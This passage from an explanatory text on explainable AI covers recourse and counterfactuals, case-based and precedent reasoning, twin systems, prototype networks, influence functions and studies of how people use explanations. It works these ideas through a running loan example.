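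r × (½ − p) in the compliant case, and r × (1 − 2p) in the defiant case

An accurate model refuses people only when p is below ½, so both amounts are positive. In an example with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

In both cases, this result requires the model to be reasonably accurate for the people who take recourse. In the defiant case, where the recommendations end doesn't matter, because the chance of repaying stays the same. In the compliant case, they must end at or near the threshold, as the closest counterfactuals do, and the threshold must be close to the point where repayment and default are equally likely. Advice that took compliant applicants well past that point would do less damage. In the example above, lending to them would cause no more mistakes than refusing them only if they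 had at least a 90% chance of repaying. Fokkema and colleagues note that existing methods don't aim for this, so any that achieve it do so by luck.

The measure also gives equal weight to refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who defaults. In the compliant case, 40 more people became able to repay and got their loans, which matters to them even though the error rate rose. Fokkema and colleagues suggest studying cases in which users and lenders count losses differently, and say the conclusions might change.

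A lender that expects people to use recourse also has a reason to become stricter in advance. If applicants will make changes worth up to 6 points, the lender can raise its threshold from 20 to 26. The same people then get loans as would have without recourse, but some have to make changes first. In the defiant case, this effort achieves nothing. In the compliant case, it makes them more likely to repay, so the error rate falls. This is the only situation in the analysis in which recourse reliably helps, and it does so by reducing defaults among the same borrowers.

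Fokkema and colleagues tested the compliant case on real data with ten classifiers and three counterfactual methods. On census data, the average error rate rose in 28 of the 30 combinations, though sometimes by less than the uncertainty. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees. On a credit data set in which 7% of people belonged to the unfavourable class, several classifiers were less accurate than a rule that approves everyone, and recourse may have reduced their errors.

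Nobody knows how the people in these data sets would have fared after changing their features, so Fokkema and colleagues estimated the outcomes with another classifier. With one simple classifier, naive Bayes, the error rate rose from 18% to 76%. Even odds at the threshold could not produce a rate that high, so either the classifier's threshold was in the wrong place or the estimates were poor for such unusual inputs. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence than the experiments. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that current recourse is not reliable enough for broad use. Their argument is convincing against advice to make the smallest change that satisfies the model, but weaker against advice that first makes people likely to repay.

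## How can past cases explain a new decision?

A case-based explanation refers to people the lender has actually dealt with, whereas a counterfactual describes an applicant who may never have existed. Suppose the loan officer can search four earlier applications. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 1 year in the job. The distances between applications use the same spreads as before: 20 for income, 4 for debt and 5 for years in the job.

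| Case | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 41 | 8 | 1 | 15 | refuse | 0.05 |
| Q | 39 | 8 | 2 | 23 | approve | 0.25 |
| S | 42 | 7 | 1 | 18 | refuse | 0.35 |
| R | 48 | 9 | 1 | 20 | approve | 0.65 |

P is the nearest case, so the simplest explanation is that the lender also refused P, who had the same debt, the same time in the job and a slightly higher income. Q, the nearest unlike neighbour, got the loan despite having the same debt as the applicant and a lower income. Unless a higher income counts against people, the second year in the job must have made the difference. The closest counterfactual led to the same conclusion, but Q is a real borrower, so the officer can look up whether Q repaid.

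### The four steps of case-based reasoning

Some systems use stored cases both to make a decision and to explain it. Aamodt and Plaza described case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps, and their names for the steps are still used.

1. Retrieve. The software finds the stored cases most similar to the new one, here P.
2. Reuse. It proposes the old solution, a refusal, for the new applicant. In richer problems it adapts the solution first, for example by offering a smaller loan to someone with a smaller income.
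3. Revise. A person or a simulation tests the proposal. The officer might know that the applicant has just signed a permanent contract, which none of the three features records, and approve the loan after all.
4. Retain. The software stores the application with its final decision for use in later searches.

The last step lets the system learn from each decision without refitting a model. *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) lists four places where such a system keeps its knowledge: the stored cases, the vocabulary that describes them, the measure of similarity, and the rules for adapting old solutions. A designer's choice in any of the four can change the decision.

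### Measuring similarity

In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a patient reminds a physician of somebody treated two weeks earlier. The memory is useful if the two share important symptoms, and useless if they share a hair colour. Software expresses this difference in weights. A weighted distance between a new case x and a stored case c is

d(x, c) = Σ wₖ × |xₖ − cₖ|

where wₖ is the weight of feature k. Setting each weight to 1 divided by the feature's spread gives the scaled distance already used for counterfactuals, which for S is 2/20 + 1/4 = 0.35.

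Many systems instead compute a similarity score from 0 to 1. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, use a weighted average of one similarity per feature. For a numeric feature, the similarity is 1 minus the difference divided by the feature's range. For a category, it is 1 if the two cases match and 0 if they don't, which is too crude for ordered categories. In their data on drinkers, the last meal could be none, a snack, lunch or a full meal, and they suggest a similarity of ⅔ between "none" and "snack" but only ⅓ between "none" and "lunch".

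The weights can come from an expert, the data or another model, and changing them may change which case ranks first. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes global weights, which stay the same for every search, from local weights, which vary with the case being explained. Local weights would suit the loan model, where the effect of another year in the job depends on the applicant.

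### Arguing from a stronger applicant

S had a higher income and less debt than the refused applicant, and had been in the job for the same time, but the lender still refused S. If the lender was right about S, it has even more reason to refuse the applicant. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument. P supports the same argument less strongly, because P was better off than the applicant on only one feature, and only slightly.

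Bridge and Cummins give the example of a friend trying to convince you that you are too drunk to drive. Someone of your weight who drank less than you and was still over the limit makes a better example than someone who drank slightly more. They cite an earlier test in which an expert preferred such a borderline case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. However, the method used in that test needed an expert to draw a curve for each feature and each possible result, to show which differences strengthen the argument.

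Their own method avoids this work. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour, then the case closest to that neighbour among those with the same result as the person in question. In a test with data from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, 27 of 30 people found its cases more convincing than those of the expert-based method. For the loan applicant, though, it returns P again, because P is 0.30 from Q and S is 0.60 from Q. Distance alone can't identify S as the stronger applicant. The software also needs information that a high income and a low debt are good.

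### Precedents in law

Courts in common-law countries have to follow certain earlier decisions, so lawyers there routinely argue from past cases. The most influential program to imitate them was HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s for American disputes about trade secrets. According to Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy*, it had only 33 cases, far too few for statistics. It compared them on 13 dimensions, such as how well the owner had guarded the secret. The values on a typical dimension range from entirely favouring one side to entirely favouring the other.

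Courts once treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car on one legal question, because all of them were dangerous but did not look it. Comparing raw facts would have missed this similarity.

HYPO sets out an argument in three stages, which fit the loan cases well.

| Stage | What HYPO does | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Cite | Finds a similar case that the first side won | The applicant cites Q, who got the loan with a lower income. |
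| Respond | Points out differences and cites counterexamples | The lender answers that Q had 2 years in the job, and cites S. |
| Rebut | Answers the counterexamples and shows that a weakness is not fatal | The applicant cites R, who got the loan with 1 year in the job. |

By the end, both sides can see that a short time in the job does not rule out a loan, and that they disagree about how much income makes up for it.

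HYPO's successor CATO replaced the dimensions with factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a factor as a stereotypical pattern of facts that favours one side, though other facts can outweigh it. One of CATO's factors is that people could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and another is that the defendant did so.

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty set out formal models of reasoning from precedent. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these, the result model. In this model, an earlier case forces the same result in a new case if the new case favours that result at least as strongly on every dimension. In the example, P and S therefore force a refusal. Q does not force an approval, because the applicant has spent less time in the job, and neither does R, because the applicant earns less. Often no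 earlier case forces a result. For a person with an income of 45, a debt of 8 and 1.5 years in the job, none of the four cases does, although the lender's formula gives a score of 19 and a refusal.

The model assumes that each dimension always affects the decision in the same direction. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a known counterexample, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging but together be a reason to go.

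Precedents can also conflict. In an example from Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo's *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), both earlier disputes involve a product that could be reverse-engineered and an owner who took security measures.

| Dispute | Owner told outsiders (favours defendant) | Defendant used deception (favours owner) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | no | owner |
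| Second | no | yes | defendant |
| New | yes | yes | ? |

The new dispute is stronger for the owner than the first case, which the owner won, but also stronger for the defendant than the second, which the defendant won. The facts alone can't resolve this conflict between the two cases. Di Florio and colleagues formalise the common-law practice of giving priority to the more recent decision of the higher court. A lender could similarly prefer recent decisions by senior staff.

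Van Woerkom and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training data behave like precedents. They used 5,873 records of people scored by the American risk-assessment tool COMPAS, showing whether each person reoffended. Only 8% of the records were consistent, meaning that no other record forced the opposite result. A few outliers caused most of the inconsistency. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend, so by a fortiori logic thousands of people who seemed less likely to reoffend should not have reoffended either. When the researchers simplified the data and relabelled them with a fixed rule about age and earlier offences, consistency rose to 100%.

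A lender's past approvals and refusals can support an a fortiori argument if the lender applied a consistent policy, since later decisions can then follow precedent. Its records of who repaid are much less suitable, because the fact that one borrower with a low income repaid doesn't guarantee that anyone else will.

### Are the cases part of the reasoning?

Schoenborn and colleagues separate case-based systems that explain their own output from methods that use cases to explain some other system. Both can show a user the same screen, but deleting a case can change the decision only in the first kind. A system that copies the decision of the nearest stored case would refuse the applicant because of P. Without P, the nearest case would be Q, and the system would approve the loan. The lender's formula gives a score of 14 whether or not P is in the store.

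P is the reason for the copying system's refusal, but it only illustrates the formula's. The illustration can still be useful if the software measures similarity in a way that matches how the model works.

### Twin systems

In a twin system, a neural network and the case-based system that explains it share data. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) gives the example of a network that predicts house prices. Its case-based twin uses weights extracted from the network to find houses that are similar in the respects that mattered to the prediction.

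Researchers have extracted these weights in several ways. Around 1999, a group in South Korea compared global schemes, which use the same weights for every input. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) fitted a linear model around one input, much as LIME later did, and used its coefficients as weights when searching for similar cases.

Today's larger networks are usually explained by comparing cases by their activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for an input. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* argues for comparing contributions instead, which are the activations multiplied by the weights connecting them to the predicted class. Suppose a network has two such units, with weights of 0.1 and 2, and predicts "refuse" if the total contribution is above 1.5.

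| | Activations | Contributions | Total | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | 5 and 1 | 0.5 and 2 | 2.5 | | |
| Case A | 5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Case B | 2 and 1 | 0.2 and 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.3 |

Case A ranks first by activations, although the network gives it the opposite result. Case B ranks first by contributions, and the network gives it the same result for nearly the same reason. In Kenny and Keane's experiments, the best weights came from DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an output and a reference output back through the network.

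Their best-known example is a handwritten 6 that a network read as a 0. The twin retrieved training images labelled 0 that look much like a cursive 6, so the mistake seems less absurd and a developer knows which labels to check.

Later twins also build counterfactuals. The software looks for two stored cases that have different results and differ in at most two features, such as P and Q. It then copies the difference to a new person. For someone with an income of 40, a debt of 9 and 1 year in the job, this gives an income of 39, a debt of 9 and 2 years in the job, which the loan model approves with a score of 21. Every value in the counterfactual comes from a real person, though not necessarily the same one. The same research covers semi-factuals, which describe changes that would *not* alter the result.

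### Prototypes and criticisms

Someone who wants to understand a whole group of decisions needs typical cases rather than near ones. A prototype is an example that represents a class. In 2016 Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo pointed out that prototypes alone encourage people to overgeneralise, and proposed also showing criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

Their method, MMD-critic, takes its name from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of cases differ:

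MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

The software adds prototypes one at a time, choosing whichever case lowers this value most. The middle term lowers the value when prototypes are close to many cases, and the last term raises it when prototypes resemble one another. The software looks for criticisms where the data are much denser or sparser than one would expect from the prototypes.

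If most approved applicants had been in their jobs for years, the prototypes of approval would all be long-serving employees, and a loan officer might conclude that the lender never lends to people who are new to their jobs. R, who got a loan after 1 year in the job, would make a good criticism.

MMD-critic selects examples from a data set, and the model takes no part in the selection unless the analyst uses its outputs or internal representation. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds prototypes into the model. Given a photograph of a bird, the network describes each patch of the image with a list of numbers. For each learned prototype, such as the head of a particular species, it finds the closest patch and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity:

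similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The tiny number ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each species. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of the same species. The user can therefore look at these patches, which explain the score because the network used them to calculate it.

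### Which training examples changed the output?

The cursive zeros resemble the misread 6, but that doesn't prove they caused the mistake. The direct test is to remove an example from the training data, train the model again and compare the outputs. Suppose a model predicts the largest loan a person can repay as a fixed fraction of income, and the fraction is fitted by least squares to three past borrowers. The fitted fraction is 0.5, so the prediction for someone with an income of 40 is 20.

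| Borrower removed | Income | Amount repaid | New prediction | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 42 | 16.8 | −3.2 | −0.76 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 20.8 | +0.8 | +0.76 |

Borrower A has exactly the same income as the new applicant, but removing A changes nothing because the other two borrowers already imply the same fraction. Borrower B's income is the furthest from the applicant's, yet removing B has the largest effect. A similarity search would therefore show A to the applicant, while a search for influence would show B.

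Retraining a large model once for every training example is out of the question. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, an older tool from statistics, to estimate the effect without retraining. If n is the number of training examples, removing example z changes the output f(x) by about

(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's error, which shows how that error changes with the model's parameters. H measures how sharply the error over all the training data curves as the parameters change, and ∇f(x) measures how sensitive this output is to them. This formula gives the last column of the table. The estimate is close for C but far too small for B, because the formula assumes that a single example makes little difference, and B provides most of the information about the fraction. This problem is less likely in a data set of thousands, where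 one example rarely dominates. Deep networks cause other errors, because their training seldom ends at a clear minimum and H is too large to compute exactly.

### Tracing what a language model wrote

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used approximate influence functions on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential texts for small models often just shared words with the output, while those for larger models were more often related to it in meaning.

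OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, searches several trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of training text for long passages that also appear word for word in the model's output. It keeps the most distinctive passages and displays the documents they come from. The search takes seconds, but it is possible only because the institute has published its models' training data. A match proves that the model was trained on the passage but not that the output depended on it, since the model might have written the same sentence without that document.

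In work presented at a conference in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google showed that the training passages that state a fact can differ from those that influence a model's answer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an ordinary keyword search was better than a gradient-based method at finding passages that state a given fact, but the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer when the researchers trained it further on them.

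### Past cases in the prompt

Many organisations now give a language model similar past cases along with the request it has to decide. Testing the influence of these cases is much easier because it requires no retraining. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and waived penalties. They supplied each request with a written policy and three near-copies of the request as past cases, and changed either the recorded decisions or the facts.

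For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but Yao and colleagues found no such tendency in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. One guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts when it was given no past cases, and in all six when it was given undecided complaints about trivial or late-reported problems. When it was given undecided complaints from guests who had no hot water, no water at all or a cancelled stay, it approved none and called the short showers a minor inconvenience.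 All six Claude and GPT models showed the same pattern. Approval rates were 13 to 41 percentage points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial.

Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek found hard to decide, and wrote the past cases to be unusually similar to them, so the effects on everyday requests are probably smaller. Even so, a list of the cases a language model was given explains its decision poorly, because a reader would assume the model treated the new request like the old ones, and in these tests it often did the opposite.

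## When do similar cases mislead?

All four cases in the loan officer's store are real, and the lender's model gives the same decision as the one recorded in each. The way the software measures distance determines which of them the applicant sees. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 1 year in the job. Suppose the software counts each year in the job ten times as heavily as before.

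| Case | Income | Debt | Years in job | Decision | Original distance | Distance with years × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 41 | 8 | 1 | refuse | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Q | 39 | 8 | 2 | approve | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| S | 42 | 7 | 1 | refuse | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| R | 48 | 9 | 1 | approve | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The nearest unlike neighbour is now R instead of Q. This switch happens when each year in the job counts more than three times as much as it did originally. From Q, the applicant would conclude that they need another year in the job, but from R, that they need a higher income. Both conclusions are true of the lender's model, so entering the two cases into it would not show which distance measure is better.

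This can happen without anyone choosing a new weight. The scaled distance divides each difference by the feature's typical spread, which was 5 years for time in the job. If nearly all the applicants had changed jobs recently, the spread might be 0.5 years, and each year of difference would count ten times as much.

Some twin systems take the feature weights from a local surrogate of the model, which ties the similarity measure to the decision but also passes on the surrogate's faults. The earlier loan surrogates gave each year in the job a weight of 0, 5 or 50 points, depending on the sample. The nearest unlike neighbour is Q with a weight of 0 or 5, and R with a weight of 50. A simple precaution is to show both cases and say how the software weighted the features.

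### Did the model use the case?

A trained neural network does not look up cases when it produces an output. A case that other software retrieves afterwards can still be connected to the output, either because the network processes the two inputs similarly or because the case influenced the network's weights during training. Resemblance between the inputs doesn't prove either connection. In the loan example, the scaled distance uses only the applicants' features, so the software would still retrieve P if the lender started deciding at random.

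In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a test. They ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained network and once with a network with random weights. If the two rankings largely agree, the similarity measure doesn't reflect what the network has learned. They also tested whether the top-ranked example belonged to the class the network had predicted, and whether it belonged to the same subclass as the input. If the network labels a cat "animal", another cat passes the subclass test and a frog fails it.

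| Similarity measure | Depends on training? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | no | 62% | 64% |
| Cosine similarity of activations in all hidden layers | no | 87% | 74% |
| Cosine similarity of activations in the last hidden layer | yes | 89% | 64% |
| Influence function | yes | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence function | yes | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | yes | over 99% | 75% |

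The second row shows that sensible-looking examples can mislead. Comparing all the hidden layers usually produced sensible examples, but the rankings for the trained and random networks were too similar. Passing the first test is only a minimum requirement, because a measure can depend on the network without finding the examples that influenced its decision.

Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example, did badly on the class tests, but this doesn't make them unfaithful. Those tests measure plausibility, or how convincing the example is to a user, and an example from another class can still affect the output. The relative version of influence functions ignores the overall size of each example's gradient, so an example that strongly affects every output no longer ranks first for all of them.

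Twin systems offer evidence that the network processes two inputs alike. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, searching for cases by feature contributions helps the case-based twin reproduce the network's predictions, which is credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. But this argument relies on fidelity, meaning how closely the twin's outputs match the network's, and two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons. A more convincing test would be to change what the two inputs share and check that the network's output changes as expected.

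Influence functions provide evidence that a case shaped the network, but their estimates can be far off, as they were for borrower B in the earlier example. A developer who wants to rely on these estimates can check their accuracy by retraining without a few of the top-ranked cases.

### Do people see the similarity that a prototype network computes?

ProtoPNet certainly uses its prototypes to make a decision, and the user sees each one beside the matching patch of the new image. This explains the decision only if the two look similar to the user for the same reasons that the model matched them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using networks trained to recognise 200 bird species.

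They first looked for patches that a network would match but people would not. In one photograph, a network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the new bird. The researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, and the network then matched the prototype more strongly to the bird's stomach, while still naming the right species. In a test on 200 photographs, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of them for one network and 93% for another.

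In the other experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as JPEG files, which leaves faint marks. When they gave the trained networks uncompressed test photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed ones. The networks had used compression marks to recognise species, while the explanations showed heads and wings. A hospital that collects scans from several sources could have the same problem, and a doctor would find it harder to spot than a mismatch in bird photographs.

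Both faults have partial remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the noise attack's success rate to 34% and 27% in the two networks, but it also lowered their accuracy, from 76% to 56% in one and from 80% to 59% in the other. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, made the similarity scores steadier and kept accuracy on the original photographs at 76% to 78%.

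These experiments relied on the researchers' own judgement of what looks similar. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to rate the matches. For ProtoTree, a decision tree whose branches test for prototypes, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, where agreement would have produced a negative correlation, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values correspond to only about ten data points each, so the two tests could easily have missed a moderate agreement.

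Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised *HIVE* for testing only two prototype models on one data set and for asking people to rate a vague idea on a fine scale. They tested six models on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Participants saw two matches at a time and chose the one whose marked regions were closer in concept, or answered "both" or "none". In a separate test, participants judged only the prototypes.

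| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |

A clear prototype therefore doesn't guarantee a clear match. Davoodi and colleagues also checked whether the ten prototypes usually displayed are enough to account for a decision. When they removed all but the ten most active prototypes, only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds stayed the same. The displayed prototypes do contribute to the calculation, but most decisions also depend on others that the user never sees.

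*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on such models and concluded that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. One reason is that a patch does not show whether the network responded to its colour, shape or texture. Some newer models try to fix this by showing several patches for each prototype or describing its colour separately. Another approach is to have people remove unsuitable prototypes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) tested this on a network trained on photographs to which the researchers had added misleading patches. They judged 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes to be clearly based on those patches. In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance how many bad prototypes there are.

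A test from October 2026 suggests that newer designs can make a model's matches easier for people to identify. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) assigns every small region of an image to exactly one learned concept and uses at most 16 concepts per image. In the test, 120 people saw patches representing one concept, then chose which of four regions in a new image the model had matched to it. They chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, compared with 60% and 52% for two earlier methods and at most 25% by chance. DisParQ's accuracy was also within 0.2 percentage points of that of the image model it is built on. These percentages are not comparable with those of Davoodi and colleagues, because picking the best of four regions is easier than judging whether a match is good. People still misjudged nearly a third of the matches, and the test did not include images altered with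 invisible noise.

### Faults in the stored cases

A good similarity measure can't make up for missing cases. If Q were not in the loan store, R would be the nearest unlike neighbour under the original measure too. A store quickly becomes sparse as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a lender with 1,000 past applicants averages less than one per combination. Collecting more cases where they are sparse would help. Until then, the software can withhold any case beyond a set distance, as the prototype model PIP-Net can abstain when it finds no confident match.

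Without such a limit, there is always a nearest case, however distant. For an applicant with an income of 100, a debt of 41 and 6 years in the job, the nearest case is R, at a distance of 11.6. R got the loan, but this applicant has a score of 18 and would be refused. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that examples which differ too much from the new case can't faithfully explain a decision, and proposes adjusting each example for its differences.

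Recording errors can be just as misleading. Suppose a clerk enters P's refusal as an approval. P then becomes the nearest unlike neighbour, and the applicant concludes that an income higher by 1 would have been enough. The a fortiori rule from legal reasoning can catch this error. S had a higher income than P, less debt and the same time in the job, so if P deserved a loan, S did too. But S is recorded as refused. The lender can then check both files, since the conflict doesn't show which entry is wrong.

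Biased decisions are harder to deal with because each one makes the others look justified. If a lender used to refuse most applicants from one district, a new applicant from there will resemble many people it refused, and the refusals will look like a consistent policy. Leaving the district out of the comparison lets the a fortiori rule flag refused applicants who were stronger than approved ones from elsewhere. This does not help if the bias works through a feature that remains in the comparison, such as time in the job. Showing who repaid instead of who was approved avoids copying the old decisions, but the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. It therefore needs to review a sample of old refusals before using them as examples.

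Case-based explanations also reveal information about other people. In a small town, an applicant might recognise Q from an income, a debt and a recent change of job, even without a name. The lender could show individual cases only to its own staff and give applicants ranges or averages that cover several people. However, a range or average taken from approved applicants can describe someone the model would refuse. The average of Q and R, who both got loans, is an income of 43.5, a debt of 8.5 and 1.5 years in the job. The loan model gives a person with these values a score of 16.5 and refuses the loan. The software should therefore run every average through the model before showing it, and do the same with the least favourable combination of values in any set of ranges.

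### Do users' ratings reward persuasion?

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, compared four ways of presenting a case. Their system predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and it showed one of the following:

- the most similar past case
- the same case with a table of similarities and differences
- the same case with a written comparison
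- the same case with the nearest unlike neighbour

Each of the 89 participants judged 12 predictions. On a five-point scale, they rated whether the explanation gave good information about the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. The nearest unlike neighbour lowered the ratings for convincingness and trust by roughly 0.3 points compared with the most similar case alone, although the researchers had expected the neighbour to help by showing where the result changes. The rating for good information also fell, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the cases were. The other three presentations did not differ significantly from one another.

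The participants were mostly young, and 90% had a background in science or technology, so other groups might react differently. More importantly, a lower rating is not necessarily a worse result. About half the predictions were wrong, and the participants did not know which. A system that is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question does not deserve much trust, so the presentation that produced the least trust may have been the most informative. It would help to know whether the nearest unlike neighbour lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for right ones, but Gates and colleagues did not report this. They cite an earlier study by Dónal Doyle and colleagues, in which such counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect.

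Other studies suggest that examples can persuade people that wrong predictions are right. In the *HIVE* study, participants shown ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 73% of the correct predictions but also 54% of the wrong ones. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* describes user tests in which similar examples improved people's opinion of individual wrong outputs, although not of a model that made many errors. An explanation can be convincing even when the decision is wrong, so asking people whether it convinces them doesn't show whether it helps them judge the decision correctly. A fairer comparison would count how many wrong predictions people accept with each presentation, and how many correct ones they reject.

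## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

People often overestimate how well they understand something, so researchers also test understanding in ways that do not rely on ratings, such as asking people to predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They tested this in two ways. In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts what the model will do when that input is changed.

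Suppose a loan officer knows that the refused applicant scored 14 and that a loan requires 20. The officer also has either the first loan surrogate, which gives no weight to time in the job, or the counterfactual "with two years in the job, the applicant would have got the loan". The table shows two test questions.

| Change to the applicant | Loan model | Prediction from the surrogate | Prediction from the counterfactual |
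|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 5 instead of 8 | 20, approve | 20, approve | none |
| 3 years in the job instead of 1 | 24, approve | 14, refuse | approve |

The surrogate helps only with the first question and the counterfactual only with the second, so which one appears more helpful can depend on which questions a researcher asks.

People can also predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. LIME usually displays the output, so people asked about the same input can just read the answer. If the model is usually right, people can do well by working out the correct answer themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore ran the forward test on different inputs from the ones they explained, and chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

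### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one, such as deciding whether to approve a loan. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to real ones. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The system explained its judgements with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

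In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the system's answers about the fat content of meals, which were explained with either similar meals or ingredient lists. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the real task, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the system's advice, and 63% of the 65 who received explanations preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the system was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. Neither the proxy task nor people's preferences in the real task would have led a designer to choose similar meals for catching errors.

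Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study an explanation to predict a system from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. In a smaller study, they asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

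The experiments compared only two explanations in one subject area, and the proxy task failed to detect a difference in accuracy rather than reversing it. Prediction tests can still show what people can learn from an explanation when they have to pay attention to it, but a separate test is needed to find out whether they will use it at work.

### Feature weights, rules and prototypes

Hase and Bansal compared five ways of explaining models that predicted whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. LIME gave weights and Anchors gave rules. The third method, a kind of counterfactual, changed the input step by step until the result changed. The fourth showed the most similar prototype, and the fifth combined all four. Thirty-two students with some background in computing or statistics predicted the models' outputs before and after seeing the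 explanations. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| *Anchors* | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Steps to another result | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

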